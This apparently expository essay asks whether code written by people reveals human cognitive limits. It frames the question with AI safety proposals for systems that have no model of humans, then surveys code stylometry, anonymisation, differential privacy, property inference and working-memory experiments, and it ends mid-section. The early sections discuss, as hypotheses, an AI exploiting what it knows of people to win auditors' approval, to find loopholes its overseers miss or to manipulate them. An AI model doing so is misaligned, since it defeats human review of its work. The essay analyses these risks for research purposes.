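# Code structure shaped by human cognitive limits as evidence about human minds

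## Why someone would want code that says nothing about people

Most source code deals with things like storage, arithmetic and networks, and never mentions people. But until recently people wrote nearly all of it, and they wrote it for colleagues who would have to read it later. They split their programs into small named pieces and laid out their loops in familiar ways, partly because a person can keep only a few things in mind at once. A large body of code therefore contains information about how people think, even with every author's name removed.

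Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, would like to build a system that is very good at technical work but has no human model. Such a system would have learned nothing that lets it predict how people think or behave. Its training data would need to reveal as little as possible about people, and code is an obvious candidate.

### The case for leaving people out

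The idea has come up several times. Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, describes an AI that its designers prevent from modelling minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. Such a system could still understand material objects and technology very well, which might be enough for some decisive achievements. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a more concrete version called "STEM AI". Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and use transparency tools (methods for inspecting a trained model's inner workings) to check that it was not reasoning about anything else.

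*Thoughts on Human Models*, written in early 2019 by Kumar and Garrabrant of the AI company DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the fullest argument for caution. Their main worry is about audits, such as when human experts review an AI's design for a new city's transit system before it is built. The experts can judge only whether the design looks good to them. If the AI knows nothing about people, a design that looks good probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for the experts' approval apart from designing a good system. If the AI has a model of people, it may have found a design that appeals to the experts more than it serves the city.

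Suppose half of all candidate designs are good and every good design passes the experts' review. If one bad design in twenty also passes, about 95% of the designs that pass are good. If the system's knowledge of the experts raises that share to one bad design in two, the figure drops to about 67%, even though the experts are just as careful. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. They admit that the problem does not disappear without human models, because people who reject odd designs and repair the system until the oddities stop are also slowly selecting for designs that fool them. They expect this selection to be weaker because it happens outside the system's own search and less often.

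Kumar and Garrabrant's other worries assume that the first powerful system will contain mistakes. A programming error that reverses the sign of an objective does less damage if the objective is about puzzles than if it is about human welfare. A system with a good model of human psychology could work out which loopholes its overseers would miss. If its goals included human values, outsiders could coerce it by threatening those values. A detailed enough simulation of a person might be able to suffer. Predicting goal-directed people might also produce goal-directed parts inside the system, though Kumar and Garrabrant think this adds only a little risk.

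By 2021 Garrabrant's emphasis had shifted to supervision. In a recorded conversation that year, Garrabrant argued that overseers may never be able to tell honest reasoning about people from the early stages of manipulating them. Detecting whether a system is thinking about people at all, rather than about transistors, seemed more feasible. An alarm for thoughts about people is useful only if those thoughts are rare in the system, so the person who cleans a corpus has to keep them rare. They will not be rare if learning to program well means learning how programmers think.

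### Shah's doubt

Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind and the other party to that conversation, agreed that few people worked on the idea and doubted that it could succeed. He argued that an AI system could behave in a vast number of ways, and that each bit of information about what people want halves the number that remain. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most bits and interpret them correctly, and such systems will understand people well. On this argument, a system without a model of humans is limited in how useful it can be. Kumar and Garrabrant had conceded something similar, writing that even if theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing were solved, it is unclear how to turn the solution into a good future.

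Someone would then have to give up the more useful systems on purpose. Shah could see this happening if one developer got so far ahead that it could do without them, which seemed particularly unlikely, or if the whole world coordinated. Shah had no strong view on coordination but guessed that other people were pessimistic about it. A reader commenting on the Arbital entry similarly wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted so large a loss of ability for the sake of safety. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* is less pessimistic about the economics, since protein folding or nanotechnology could be very lucrative, but it notes that a system that must not think about people cannot help align later systems with them.

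In 2021 Shah accepted that AI could do some scientific work this way, citing DeepMind's protein-structure program AlphaFold, but would have bet against a general scientific reasoner. Shah thought plans in which humans oversee the system's reasoning were more than a hundred times as likely to work. Another worry was that, although ignorance of people might make a system only somewhat above human ability safer, a far stronger one with its own goals would have a reason to learn about them and could do it quickly. Garrabrant did not claim good odds either, but wanted the option explored because the others looked bad too.

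Most work on safe design has let AI systems learn about people. In 2026, the research organisation LawZero published a safety case for a "Scientist AI" that learns from human text and is taught to separate "someone claimed X" from "X is true". Shah's objection is a strong argument against relying entirely on an AI's ignorance of people, but it has less force against measuring how much a given corpus would teach an AI about them. That would be worth knowing whether or not the AI is meant to learn about people.

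### Information that leaks in anyway

Another objection, which applies directly to code and which Kumar and Garrabrant raised against their own idea, is that even a task as abstract as solving puzzles contains some information about whoever designed the puzzles. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had gone further in *Superintelligence* (2014). He argued that a superintelligent AI whose only data concern peptide chemistry might use what the data include and leave out to infer the state of human science, the instruments that chemists use, and something about the brains and societies behind the work. Even with no data, it might still learn from examining itself, including "the design choices reflected in its source code".

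That remark is about an AI far beyond human ability reading its own program. Bostrom didn't estimate how much such an AI could learn, and concluded only that keeping information from an AI should not be the main safeguard. It could still serve as an extra one during development. Code from many other people should tell a reader more about people than one program does, though, because a pattern that appears across thousands of unrelated projects is hard to explain as an accident.

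Some leakage is certain, so the dispute is over how much of it matters. Kumar and Garrabrant think developers should choose early between modelling humans very well and not modelling them at all, and on that view a half-cleaned corpus may be worth very little. Shah prefers a scale from 0 to 10, on which even the knowledge that humans decided to build the system counts for something, so a half-cleaned corpus is still worth having.

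### Why code looks safe

Removing a subject from training data can work, which is one reason for optimism. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (2025) describes a project called Deep Ignorance, in which researchers trained versions of an open model on data without material related to bioweapons. The models became less able to produce harmful information, did as well as before on most other tasks, and were harder to tamper with afterwards. But a filter can find documents about bioweapons, while the evidence of how programmers think is spread thinly across all code files.

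Code also seems easy to separate into a part for machines and a part for people. *NatGen* (2022), a paper on training models to rewrite code, distinguishes a formal channel, which compilers and other tools use, from a natural channel of variable names and comments, which people use to understand the program. Someone might therefore expect that deleting the comments and replacing the names with meaningless labels would leave only mechanism.

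However, the formal part also has human readers. Monperrus (2026) writes in *Knowledge as Code* that a program has two readers, a human who recovers its meaning and a machine that executes it, and cites Donald Knuth's advice to concentrate on "explaining to human beings what we want a computer to do". *A Survey of Machine Learning for Big Code and Naturalness* (2017) lists blocks and functions, along with names, among the natural units of meaning in code. *Studying the Difference Between Natural and Programming Language Corpora* (2018) suggests that programmers may keep to a simple, repetitive style because code takes more effort to read than prose.

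Casalnuovo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Do People Prefer "Natural" code?*, tested a version of this idea. A programmer who wants to add one to a counter can write `i = i + 1` or `i = 1 + i`. The machine does the same thing either way, and nearly everyone writes the former. In general, if C₁ to Cₙ are different ways to write a computation M, a writer who cared only about the machine would have no reason to favour any of them for its looks. The hypothesis is that one form, or a few, will be far more common than the rest:

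p(Cᵢ | M) ≫ p(Cⱼ | M)

The researchers trained a simple statistical model, which predicts each symbol from the few before it, on a large collection of Java programs. They then took expressions from other Java projects, swapped the two sides of additions, multiplications and comparisons without changing the meaning, and measured the probability the model assigned to each version. The original was 1.68 times as probable as the swapped form for additions and multiplications, and about 2.3 times as probable for comparisons such as `a <= b`.

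The researchers also repeated the test after replacing names with generic labels and simplifying most of the constants. The ratio for comparisons then rose to about 3.3. At least for this kind of expression, the preference does not depend on the words, so deleting the natural channel does not remove it. The preference was weaker elsewhere, and removing unneeded brackets made no significant difference to the basic model.

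Finally, Casalnuovo and colleagues showed pairs of equivalent lines to 60 people who had passed a short Java test and asked which they preferred. The participants agreed with the model 61.9% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This is a modest result, and predicting taste in code is a long way from knowing how to deceive anyone. Still, statistics about some programmers' Java predicted the preferences of strangers, which makes this a weak human model by the definition above.

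### The parts of a program and the limits of memory

A function is a named piece of a program that takes values, does a job and usually returns a result. Other parts of the program call it by name. A module is a group of functions and data with few connections to the rest of the program. A compiler translates source code into a binary, a file of instructions for a processor. During translation, it holds the program in an intermediate representation, a plainer and more uniform form in which it can rearrange and shorten the program's work.

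A processor can run one enormous function about as well as a hundred small ones, so it has little use for most of these divisions. People find the small ones easier to read, which is usually explained by working memory, the small store in which a person keeps items in mind while using them. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller put the span of immediate memory at about seven items, give or take two. In 2001 Nelson Cowan argued for about four when people can't rehearse or group the items. An item can be a familiar group that a person treats as one thing, so a function's name can serve as a single item in place of the lines behind it. How well experiments on programmers support this explanation is a separate question. If it is right, code contains a clue to how much a reviewer can follow before losing track, which is the weakness an auditor would least like an AI to know about.

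### A short program

A small C program, which works out the price of a customer's order, shows where the information sits.

```c
struct line { double price; int quantity; };

double line_total(double price, int quantity) {
    return price * quantity;
}

double discount(double total) {
    if (total > 100)
        total = total * 0.9;
    return total;
}

double order_total(struct line *lines, int n) {
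    double total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total = total + line_total(lines[i].price, lines[i].quantity);
    return discount(total);
}
```

The function `order_total` adds up what `line_total` returns for each line of the order and passes the sum to `discount`, which takes 10% off any total above 100.

The content of a program is what it is about: its names, comments, constants and task. A reader who had never met a human could gather from this content that the programmers trade goods for money, buy several of a thing at once, and reward large purchases. The reader could also guess that they count in tens, because nothing in the hardware favours 100 as a threshold and the usual binary format for fractions cannot store 0.9 exactly. Both constants belong to the formal channel, so they would remain even if someone deleted every comment and scrambled every name.

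The structure is how the program divides and arranges the work. Rename the functions `f1`, `f2` and `f3`, change 100 to 128 and 0.9 to 0.875, and the structure is exactly as it was: three small functions, one of which calls the other two. Or keep the content and change the structure:

```c
double order_total(struct line *lines, int n) {
    double total = 0;
    for (int i = 0; i < n; i++)
        total = total + lines[i].price * lines[i].quantity;
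    return total > 100 ? total * 0.9 : total;
}
```

This version gives the same answer for every order. It keeps the prices and the round numbers but removes the division into three.

It is harder to tell what that division reveals about people than what the prices reveal. The division may well come from a limit of memory, since it lets a reader check `discount` without thinking about the loop. Regularities of this sort, common to human programmers in general, are shared human traces, whereas author traces distinguish one programmer from another. But a shop may also want to change its discount without changing anything else, or to use it in a second program, and a programmer with unlimited memory would have those reasons too.

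## Deciding what to remove: the author's identity or the marks of human thinking

Most research on removing human traces from code has aimed to hide who wrote it. Stylometry, the identification of authors from measurable habits of style, works well enough on code to endanger programmers who need to stay anonymous. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code*, Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues (2022) cite a system that identified authors with 96% accuracy in a collection of code by 1,600 developers, and they worry about people in repressive countries who write tools against censorship. Methods for protecting these programmers target the traces that identify individual authors, and removing all of those from a corpus can still leave the traces that human programmers share.

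### An average, a deviation and noise

Take any feature of code that someone can measure, such as the number of lines in a function. A simple model treats each measurement as a sum:

xᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

Here xᵢⱼ is the length of the j-th function by author i, and μ is the average over human programmers. The deviation aᵢ is how much author i tends to differ from that average. The noise eᵢⱼ covers whatever makes functions by the same author differ in length. Traces of individual authors are in the aᵢ, and any shared human trace is in μ.

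Suppose three authors average 18, 25 and 32 lines per function. The average of the three is 25, and their deviations from it are −7, 0 and +7. If one of them wrote an unsigned program with functions of about 31 lines, the third author would be a good guess. Now suppose a tool splits and merges functions until each author averages 25. The deviations disappear, so function length no longer helps identify the author. The shared average of 25 remains and is easier to find than before, because any one author's code is now enough to show it.

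If the tool's designer had chosen 60 instead of 25, the tool would have hidden the authors equally well, but the 25 would have disappeared from this feature. For someone who only wants anonymity, the only reason to choose 25 is that a typical value requires fewer changes and keeps the code readable.

A large corpus makes μ very well known. If the authors' deviations are independent and have standard deviation σ, and each author has written enough functions for the noise to cancel out, then the average over n authors typically misses μ by about

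σ / √n

The deviations in the example have a standard deviation of 7, so three authors leave an error of about 4 lines. Three hundred authors with the same spread would leave an error of 0.4, and 30,000 would leave 0.04. The error falls more slowly when authors copy from one another or follow the same style guide, because they are not independent.

Some shared traces, such as the common preference for `i = i + 1`, reveal almost nothing about who wrote the code, so a tool built for anonymity could leave them alone. Individual programmers' deviations from the average also contain some information about people in general, since their spread shows how much programmers differ. Someone who wants an AI without a model of humans would want to remove that information too, though the average is probably more useful to know about a stranger.

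### Why no tool can hide every author

Horlboge and colleagues adapted their definition of anonymity from data privacy, where a record is k-anonymous if nobody can tell it from at least k − 1 others. An attribution method A takes a program p and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 for each of n candidate authors. The program is k-anonymous against A if the true author gets the same confidence as at least k − 1 other candidates and no single candidate has the highest confidence. It is universally k-anonymous if this holds against every possible attribution method. The universal version matters because programmers who want to stay anonymous rarely know which method someone will use to identify them.

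An anonymisation method takes a program and returns one that gives the same output for every input. No algorithm of this kind can make every program universally k-anonymous. The proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to decide whether two arbitrary programs do the same thing, which no algorithm can do.

1. Take two programs with different texts, p₁ by one author and p₂ by another. Suppose that Y exists, and run it on both.
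2. Suppose that p₁ and p₂ do the same thing but Y(p₁) and Y(p₂) still differ. Call the difference δ. Since the behaviour is the same, δ can come only from the way the two authors write.
3. Someone could then build an attribution method that looks for δ, naming the first author if it is present and the second if it is not. This method would identify both authors, so Y would have failed. Y must therefore produce the same text for both programs.
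4. Suppose instead that p₁ and p₂ do different things. Y preserves behaviour, so Y(p₁) and Y(p₂) also do different things and cannot be the same text.
5. The two outputs are therefore identical if and only if the two programs are equivalent. Anyone could decide equivalence by running Y twice and comparing the results. No algorithm can do this for all programs, so Y cannot exist.

The proof sets a very high standard, since the attribution method in step 3 already contains δ, which a real attacker would have to discover. The theorem also concerns arbitrary programs. If a program has no loops and reads only a few fixed-size numbers, a computer can in principle compare it with another by trying every input. Horlboge and colleagues accept that guaranteed anonymity might be possible in limited settings.

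Even if Y existed, it could leave in place the marks of human thinking that programmers share. It would have to turn all equivalent programs into one text, but that text could be any program equivalent to them. Horlboge and colleagues print four C programs that find the greatest common divisor of two numbers. One uses a short, ordinary `while` loop, and another jumps back to its start with `goto`, a command that many programmers avoid. If Y turned all four into the ordinary loop, it would perfectly hide each author's identity but keep the form that people find easiest. Y would also have to preserve what each program does, so a rule such as a shop's 10% discount on orders above 100 would remain.

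The definition of k-anonymity compares the candidate authors only with one another, so a trait they all share never counts against anonymity. The likelihood ratio between two authors is the probability of an observation if one of them wrote the code, divided by its probability if the other did. In the additive model, if every aᵢ is zero and the noise is alike for everyone, this ratio is 1 for any two authors, whether μ is 25 or 2,500.

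### Tests on 30 developers

Since universal anonymity is out of reach, Horlboge and colleagues propose a weaker standard called k-uncertainty, which requires at least k − 1 other candidates to have confidences close to the true author's. To score a program, they take the true author's confidence and the k − 1 closest to it, then subtract the gap between the highest and lowest from 1. Suppose k is 3 and four candidates have confidences of 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 and 0. The score is 0.3, which is poor protection, if the first candidate wrote the program, and 0.9 if the second did. As a rule of thumb, the researchers ask for a score of at least 1 − 1/n for n candidates, which is just under 0.97 when there are 30.

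Accuracy is easier to compare across attribution methods than the score, which depends on how each method spreads its confidence. On unprotected code, one method identified 68.8% of authors with an average score of 0.84, while another identified 75.4% with an average score of only 0.26.

The data were 240 C programs that 30 people wrote for Google's Code Jam contest between 2012 and 2014. Everyone had solved the same eight tasks, so the programs differed mostly because different people wrote them. The researchers removed comments and made the layout uniform, then trained the two attribution methods on seven tasks and tested them on the eighth. One method, a random forest, combines many decision trees and used both the words and the grammatical structure of the code. The other, a neural network, used only the words.

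The researchers tried four kinds of protection:

- Thirteen normalisation rules renamed variables, reduced the variety of data types and simplified control structures.
- A style-imitation program made changes designed to fool a particular attribution method.
- The obfuscator Stunnix scrambled names and constants.
- Tigress, a stronger obfuscator, merged functions and translated them into instructions for an invented machine that it built into the program.

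The table gives the share of programs that each method attributed correctly. An unaware attacker was trained only on ordinary code, while an aware one was also trained on protected code. Guessing would be right 3.3% of the time.

| Protection | Random forest, unaware | Random forest, aware | Neural network, unaware | Neural network, aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | – | 75.4% | – |
| Normalisation | 20.4% | 53.3% | 14.6% | 52.9% |
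| Style imitation | 11.7% | 68.8% | 5.0% | 56.3% |
| Stunnix | 37.1% | 62.5% | 39.2% | 50.4% |
| Tigress | 3.3% | 24.6% | 3.3% | 12.1% |
| Tigress with further clues removed | – | 7.1% | – | 5.8% |

Tigress reduced an unaware attacker's accuracy to the level of guessing. An aware attacker still attributed 24.6% of programs correctly, more than seven times the rate of guessing. The aware attacker's results for normalisation and imitation somewhat understate the protection, because those tests mixed protected programs with their originals.

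To find the remaining clues, the researchers deleted one piece of a program at a time, ran Tigress again and checked how the attribution changed. Tigress hides the text of messages but leaves an empty function for each one, so an attacker can count them. It hides the names of library functions but not always the names of their parameters. Removing these clues and a few others lowered accuracy to 7.1% and 5.8%. They could do this only because they had the attribution methods to check their progress.

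One of their fixes shows how the two goals differ. Authors differ in which library functions they call, so the researchers added at least one call to every library function used in the dataset. This makes the list of functions called useless for identifying an author, but every file now contains the combined choices of 30 people. All the protections except Tigress also left each program's overall organisation unchanged. Tigress merges functions, so it may well remove some traces that human authors share by accident, but these tests measured only whether the author could be identified.

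Asking an AI model to disguise code has similar limits. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry*, Pordanesh and Tan (2026) had two old models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, rewrite ten Java samples in several ways. About a quarter of the 160 rewrites escaped a classifier that guessed which project a sample came from, and many of those the researchers tested no longer compiled. Current models would probably do much better. But some of the prompts asked for the style of a famous programmer, which replaces one person's traces with another's.

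### Privacy for individuals and facts about populations

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for people whose records go into a study or a trained model. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, explain it with a medical study that finds smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that someone smokes may then raise that person's premiums. Dwork and Roth hold that the study has not leaked the smoker's information, because it would have reached the same conclusion without the smoker's record.

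Formally, let x and y be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be a randomised procedure that publishes something about a dataset. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(y) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε and a tiny δ mean that no single record changes the results much.

An old survey technique for embarrassing questions shows how random noise can protect individuals while preserving the average. Each person flips a coin and answers truthfully if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the person flips again and answers "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. A "yes" proves little, because even people with nothing to hide give that answer a quarter of the time. If p is the share of people whose true answer is "yes", the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. A survey with 40% "yes" answers therefore gives an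 estimate of 30% for p, which becomes more accurate as more people answer. Traces of human thinking that programmers share survive in the same way, because the noise that hides each author averages out over many authors.

The guarantee weakens when many records change together. With δ = 0, a procedure that protects one record at level ε protects a group of k records only at level kε. If ε is 2, changing one record can change the probability of a result by a factor of about 7, and changing ten can change it by a factor of nearly 500 million. Dwork and Roth consider this weakening desirable, because a survey of cancer patients should produce different results if someone replaces all the patients with healthy teenagers. Replacing every human author in a corpus with a non-human one is the same kind of change, but someone cleaning the corpus wants to eliminate the resulting difference.

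Google's VaultGemma, a language model with a billion parameters, is a practical example. Its developers trained it with differential privacy from the start, on text that included code. The technical report, *VaultGemma* by Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), gives a privacy guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for sequences of 1,024 tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). The developers prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training samples and detected no memorised continuations.

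In *VaultGemma*, the announcement of the model, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that it essentially does not learn a fact that occurs in only one training sequence, but generally learns one that occurs in many. A habit common to programmers occurs in a huge number of sequences, and a habit of one productive programmer may also occur in many. Because the guarantee covers sequences rather than people, training in this way might fail to hide even some author traces.

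### Inferring a property of the whole training set

Another branch of privacy research studies the leakage that differential privacy permits. In distribution inference, also called property inference, an attacker examines a trained model to learn a statistical fact about its training data. *Distribution inference risks* (2022) gives the mean age of the people in the data as an example. For a model trained on code, the mean length of the functions would be a similar fact.

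Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define a distribution inference attack as a game. A trainer picks one of two distributions at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The attacker knows both distributions, sees the model and guesses which distribution the trainer used. In one of their examples, 80% of a company's emails are negative in tone under one distribution and 50% under the other, and the attacker tries to infer the right distribution from the company's spam filter. Differential privacy does not prevent this, because it masks individual records while the attacker wants a fact about all of them. Deleting the sensitive attribute does not work well either, because other attributes correlate with it.

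*Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) notes that the amount of leakage is often minimal in practice, but it can be large with language models. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on conversations between patients and doctors, in which 30%, 50% or 70% of the patients were women. They gave each model openings such as "Hi, doctor, I have a medical question" and used the share of women among the patients it generated to estimate the share in its training data. For a Llama-3 model trained to continue the whole conversation, the estimates were off by only about 1 percentage point.

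When the model had learned to produce only the doctor's replies, the same method was off by 6 to 24 points, probably because the clues to a patient's sex are mostly in the patient's words. Developers usually train a model on code by having it predict the whole text, which resembles the more revealing case. An AI that learns from a corpus of code could therefore pick up the corpus's averages even though nobody gave it that task.

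Defences exist, but whoever applies them must know which property to hide. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* recommends resampling the data, such as by dropping records until half the patients are women. Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, instead adjusted a trained model until its outputs had a chosen proportion of women. In one setting this raised the attacker's typical error from 3.5 percentage points to between 14 and 17, slightly worse than guessing. But in a further test, the frequency of the word "her" in the outputs still tracked the true share of women almost as closely as before, so changing what a model tends to write does not necessarily remove what it has learned.

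### Why the comparison needs code that people did not write

Resampling works on patients because some are women and some are men. In a corpus written entirely by people, every file has a human author, and there is no other group to sample from. The average μ then combines everything that the files have in common:

μ = h + r

Here h is the part that comes from human limits and habits, and r is the part that comes from everything else, such as the programming language, the tasks and the need to change one piece of a program without touching the rest. We can measure only the sum from human code. If the sum is 25 lines, then h = 0 and r = 25 fit the data perfectly, and so do h = −35 and r = 60. Code from more human authors would make the estimate of the sum more precise, but it wouldn't help us choose between these explanations.

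Suppose someone obtains programs for the same tasks, in the same language, from a source without human limits or habits. If the functions in these programs average 60 lines, then r is 60 and h is −35, so human limits and habits shorten functions by 35 lines. If they average 25 lines, as the human-written functions do, then h is zero and average function length is not a shared human trace.

The same applies to traits that are either present or absent. If every human-written program has a certain trait, the probability of the trait given a human author is 1, but the likelihood ratio also depends on how often the trait appears in programs that people did not write. The ratio is only 2 if half of those programs have the trait, but it is 1,000 if one in a thousand does, which makes the trait strong evidence of a human author. Testing what a cleaned corpus still reveals also requires a set of programs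 that people did not write, called a contrast set.

A good comparison for human code is hard to find. An AI model that learned from human code may reproduce human habits, and a compiler's output still depends on the human source. Better candidates may come from superoptimisers, which search for the shortest or fastest code equivalent to a given fragment, or from programs generated without human examples. The tasks must also match. If the human programs run websites and the others sort five numbers, a difference in function length may be due entirely to the tasks.

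An AI that learns from human code alone faces the same difficulty, but this is limited protection. A capable system that understood processors could work out that they have little use for most function boundaries, and look for another reason the boundaries exist. Suri and Evans point out that an attacker needs only "hypotheses worth testing", and an AI could come up with those by itself. Ordinary code collections also contain some program-generated files, which may already provide a little contrast with human code. Anyone who gathers more generated code to test a corpus should probably keep it out of the training data, where it would help the AI separate h from r.

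## Checking function size and nesting against experiments on memory

Experiments can measure the limits of people's memory directly, which nobody can do from human-written code alone. They can also test whether readers make more mistakes when they have to remember more to follow the code. If programmers write small functions with shallow nesting and few variables because memory is limited, the usual function length, nesting depth and number of variables in real code should bear some relation to how much people can hold in mind.

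### Keeping track of variables

Tracing a program means working out by hand what it does with particular values. In *The Role of Working Memory in Program Tracing*, Crichton, Agrawala and Hanrahan (2021) ran four online experiments on tracing, each with 15 people who had passed a short Python test. They dropped one to three people from each of three experiments for poor results.

In the first experiment, participants saw ten assignments such as `x = 4` for two seconds each and then had to give the value of every variable, in random order. They recalled 6.5 values on average when the names were single letters and 7.2 when they were common nouns, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Crichton and colleagues conclude that people can hold about seven pairs of names and values.

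Scores varied widely around that average. A third of participants averaged at least nine out of ten with both kinds of name, so the test was too short to find their limit. The researchers also had to trust people at home not to write anything down. Participants had some time to rehearse, which may be why the result is higher than Cowan's estimate of about four items.

The second experiment added arithmetic. Participants saw an 11-line program one line at a time and could not look back. Each line defined a new variable, usually by adding or subtracting earlier ones, and the trial ended at the first wrong answer. On average, participants reached line 8, from which the researchers estimate a capacity of about six variables.

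Of the 101 wrong answers, 53 could be explained by a swap between two variables. If `x` is 7, `t` is 6 and `b` is 13, someone who gives 7 as the value of `b - x` has probably used `t` in place of `x`. The median swap came at line 7 and the median calculation error at line 3.5, as one would expect if memory gradually fills up. Part of this pattern may come from the scoring, though, because the more variables a program has, the more likely an ordinary arithmetic slip is to match some swap by chance.

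Programmers can usually look back, so the third experiment put the whole program on the screen but blurred each line until the participant's mouse was over it. Some participants read from the top down. Others began with the last line and looked up each variable when they needed it, and they returned to each line 1.37 more times on average. Crichton and colleagues treat these returns as signs of forgetting, although reading from the end requires some of them even if the reader forgets nothing. It made no significant difference whether the program used a variable soon after defining it or much later.

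The fourth experiment is the most relevant to small functions. Each calculation was in its own function, and participants could open only one function at a time. Working back from the final result no longer led to more returns than other approaches, apparently because the functions made the others harder. The results give no evidence that dividing the program relieved anyone's memory. But the functions had meaningless one-letter names, so participants had to open each one to learn what it did, which a name like `discount` might have made unnecessary.

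The evidence on nesting is more direct. Crichton and colleagues cite research in which students solving problems in the language Lisp made more memory errors when expressions were more deeply nested. A reader of a nested expression has to put one unfinished calculation aside to start another, then remember where the first one stopped.

### Brain activity during code reading

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. According to Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023), the first fMRI study of code reading found activity in five areas that earlier research had connected with working memory, attention and language. A later study found less activity when the code contained familiar cues to its purpose. This fits the idea that a reader who recognises a pattern can store it as a single item. However, most brain areas take part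 in several kinds of task, so activity in one is weak evidence that a person is using memory in particular.

*Comprehension of computer code relies primarily on domain-general executive brain regions* (Ivanova, Srikant and colleagues, 2020) reduced this problem by first having each participant remember the positions of squares. This separate memory task located the person's "multiple demand" system, a network active in many kinds of difficult thinking. Then 24 people read short Python programs and 19 read programs in ScratchJr, a picture-based language for children. For comparison, both groups also read problems in ordinary sentences that required the same operations.

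In both programming languages, the multiple demand system responded more strongly to code than to the sentences, while the brain's language system responded more weakly. No part of the multiple demand system was specific to code. Replacing English variable names with Japanese ones did not change the language system's response, even in people who knew no Japanese. Loops and branches produced only slightly more activity in the multiple demand system than plain sequences of instructions did.

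Liu, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Computer code comprehension shares neural resources with formal logical inference*, scanned programmers with an average of 11 years' experience. Activity during code reading overlapped most with activity during formal logic, and less with activity during mathematics, language and a simple test of attention to rules. This is weak evidence against a role for memory, because the researchers subtracted the activity recorded while people memorised scrambled code, which would have removed much of the activity that comes from holding symbols in mind.

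Reading code therefore seems to depend on general abilities that people also use for other hard problems. This makes it more plausible that an AI could learn something from code about people beyond their programming, but it does not show that programmers size their functions to suit those abilities.

### Scores for complexity

The best-known measure of how hard a function is to understand is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. It counts the independent paths through a function, usually the number of decisions plus one. In the order program from earlier, `discount` has one `if` and `order_total` has one loop, so each scores 2, while `line_total` scores 1. The version that combines all three functions scores 3.

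*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics* (Peitek, Apel and colleagues, 2021) compared 41 such scores with the performance and brain activity of 19 students. The students had up to a minute to work out what each of 16 short Java programs would print. McCabe's score had almost no relation to their speed, accuracy or brain activity. Two programs both scored 7, but every student solved one, in about 22 seconds on average, while only 32% solved the other, in about 50 seconds.

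Activity in a brain area associated with attention and working memory had a correlation of 0.38 with a measure of the program's vocabulary, 0.32 with the number of dependencies between values, and 0.04 with McCabe's score. The maximum depth of nested loops also tracked brain activity better than McCabe's score did. Peitek and colleagues advise programmers to limit variables, nesting and the flow of data within a function.

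These correlations are modest and come from only 16 programs. In a sample that small, two unrelated measurements would often show a correlation of about 0.2 by chance, and comparing 41 scores with several brain areas makes it more likely that some will correlate by chance. The programs' McCabe scores ranged only from 3 to 8, so the experiment could not show whether anything changes at 10, the limit above which many code-checking tools flag a function.

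In 2017 the code-analysis company SonarSource introduced a score called Cognitive Complexity to account for nesting. It adds one point for each loop, condition or other break in the straight path through the code, plus another for every level of nesting around it. Three `if` statements in a row score 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and three nested inside one another score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, whereas McCabe's score is 4 in both cases.

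*An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity* (Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner, 2020) tested the new score on about 24,000 human evaluations of 427 pieces of code from ten earlier experiments. The table gives the score's average correlation with each measure of understanding.

| Measure | Experiments | Pieces of code | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 327 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
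| Correct answers | 6 | 269 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Ratings of how easy the code is | 4 | 203 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity | 1 | 12 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

The result for time is good by the standards of the field. An earlier study of 121 other measures found only one that correlated with time, with a correlation of 0.11. But long pieces of code take longer to read and usually contain more loops and conditions, so the score could predict time even if nesting made no difference. The weak result for correct answers may mean that people compensated for harder code by reading it more slowly.

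Experiments also measure understanding in different ways. Oliveira, Bruno and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Code Readability and Legibility*, reviewed 54 studies that compared different ways of writing the same code. Forty-five measured whether people answered correctly, but the task could be predicting the code's output, explaining its purpose or recalling its text. Nine relied entirely on people's opinions. Tasks that require memory are better evidence about it than ratings of how pleasant the code looks.

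### A model trained on psychology experiments

Centaur is a version of the language model Llama 3.1 that psychologists trained further on people's responses in 160 experiments, including tests of memory and decision-making. None involved reading code. If general habits of thought shape how people read programs, this training should help Centaur predict programmers' answers.

*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, July 2026) tested this on data from nine earlier studies. The researchers gave Centaur and the original Llama the code, the instructions and each participant's previous answers, then recorded the probability each model assigned to the participant's next answer. The loss is the negative logarithm of that probability, so a lower loss means a better prediction.

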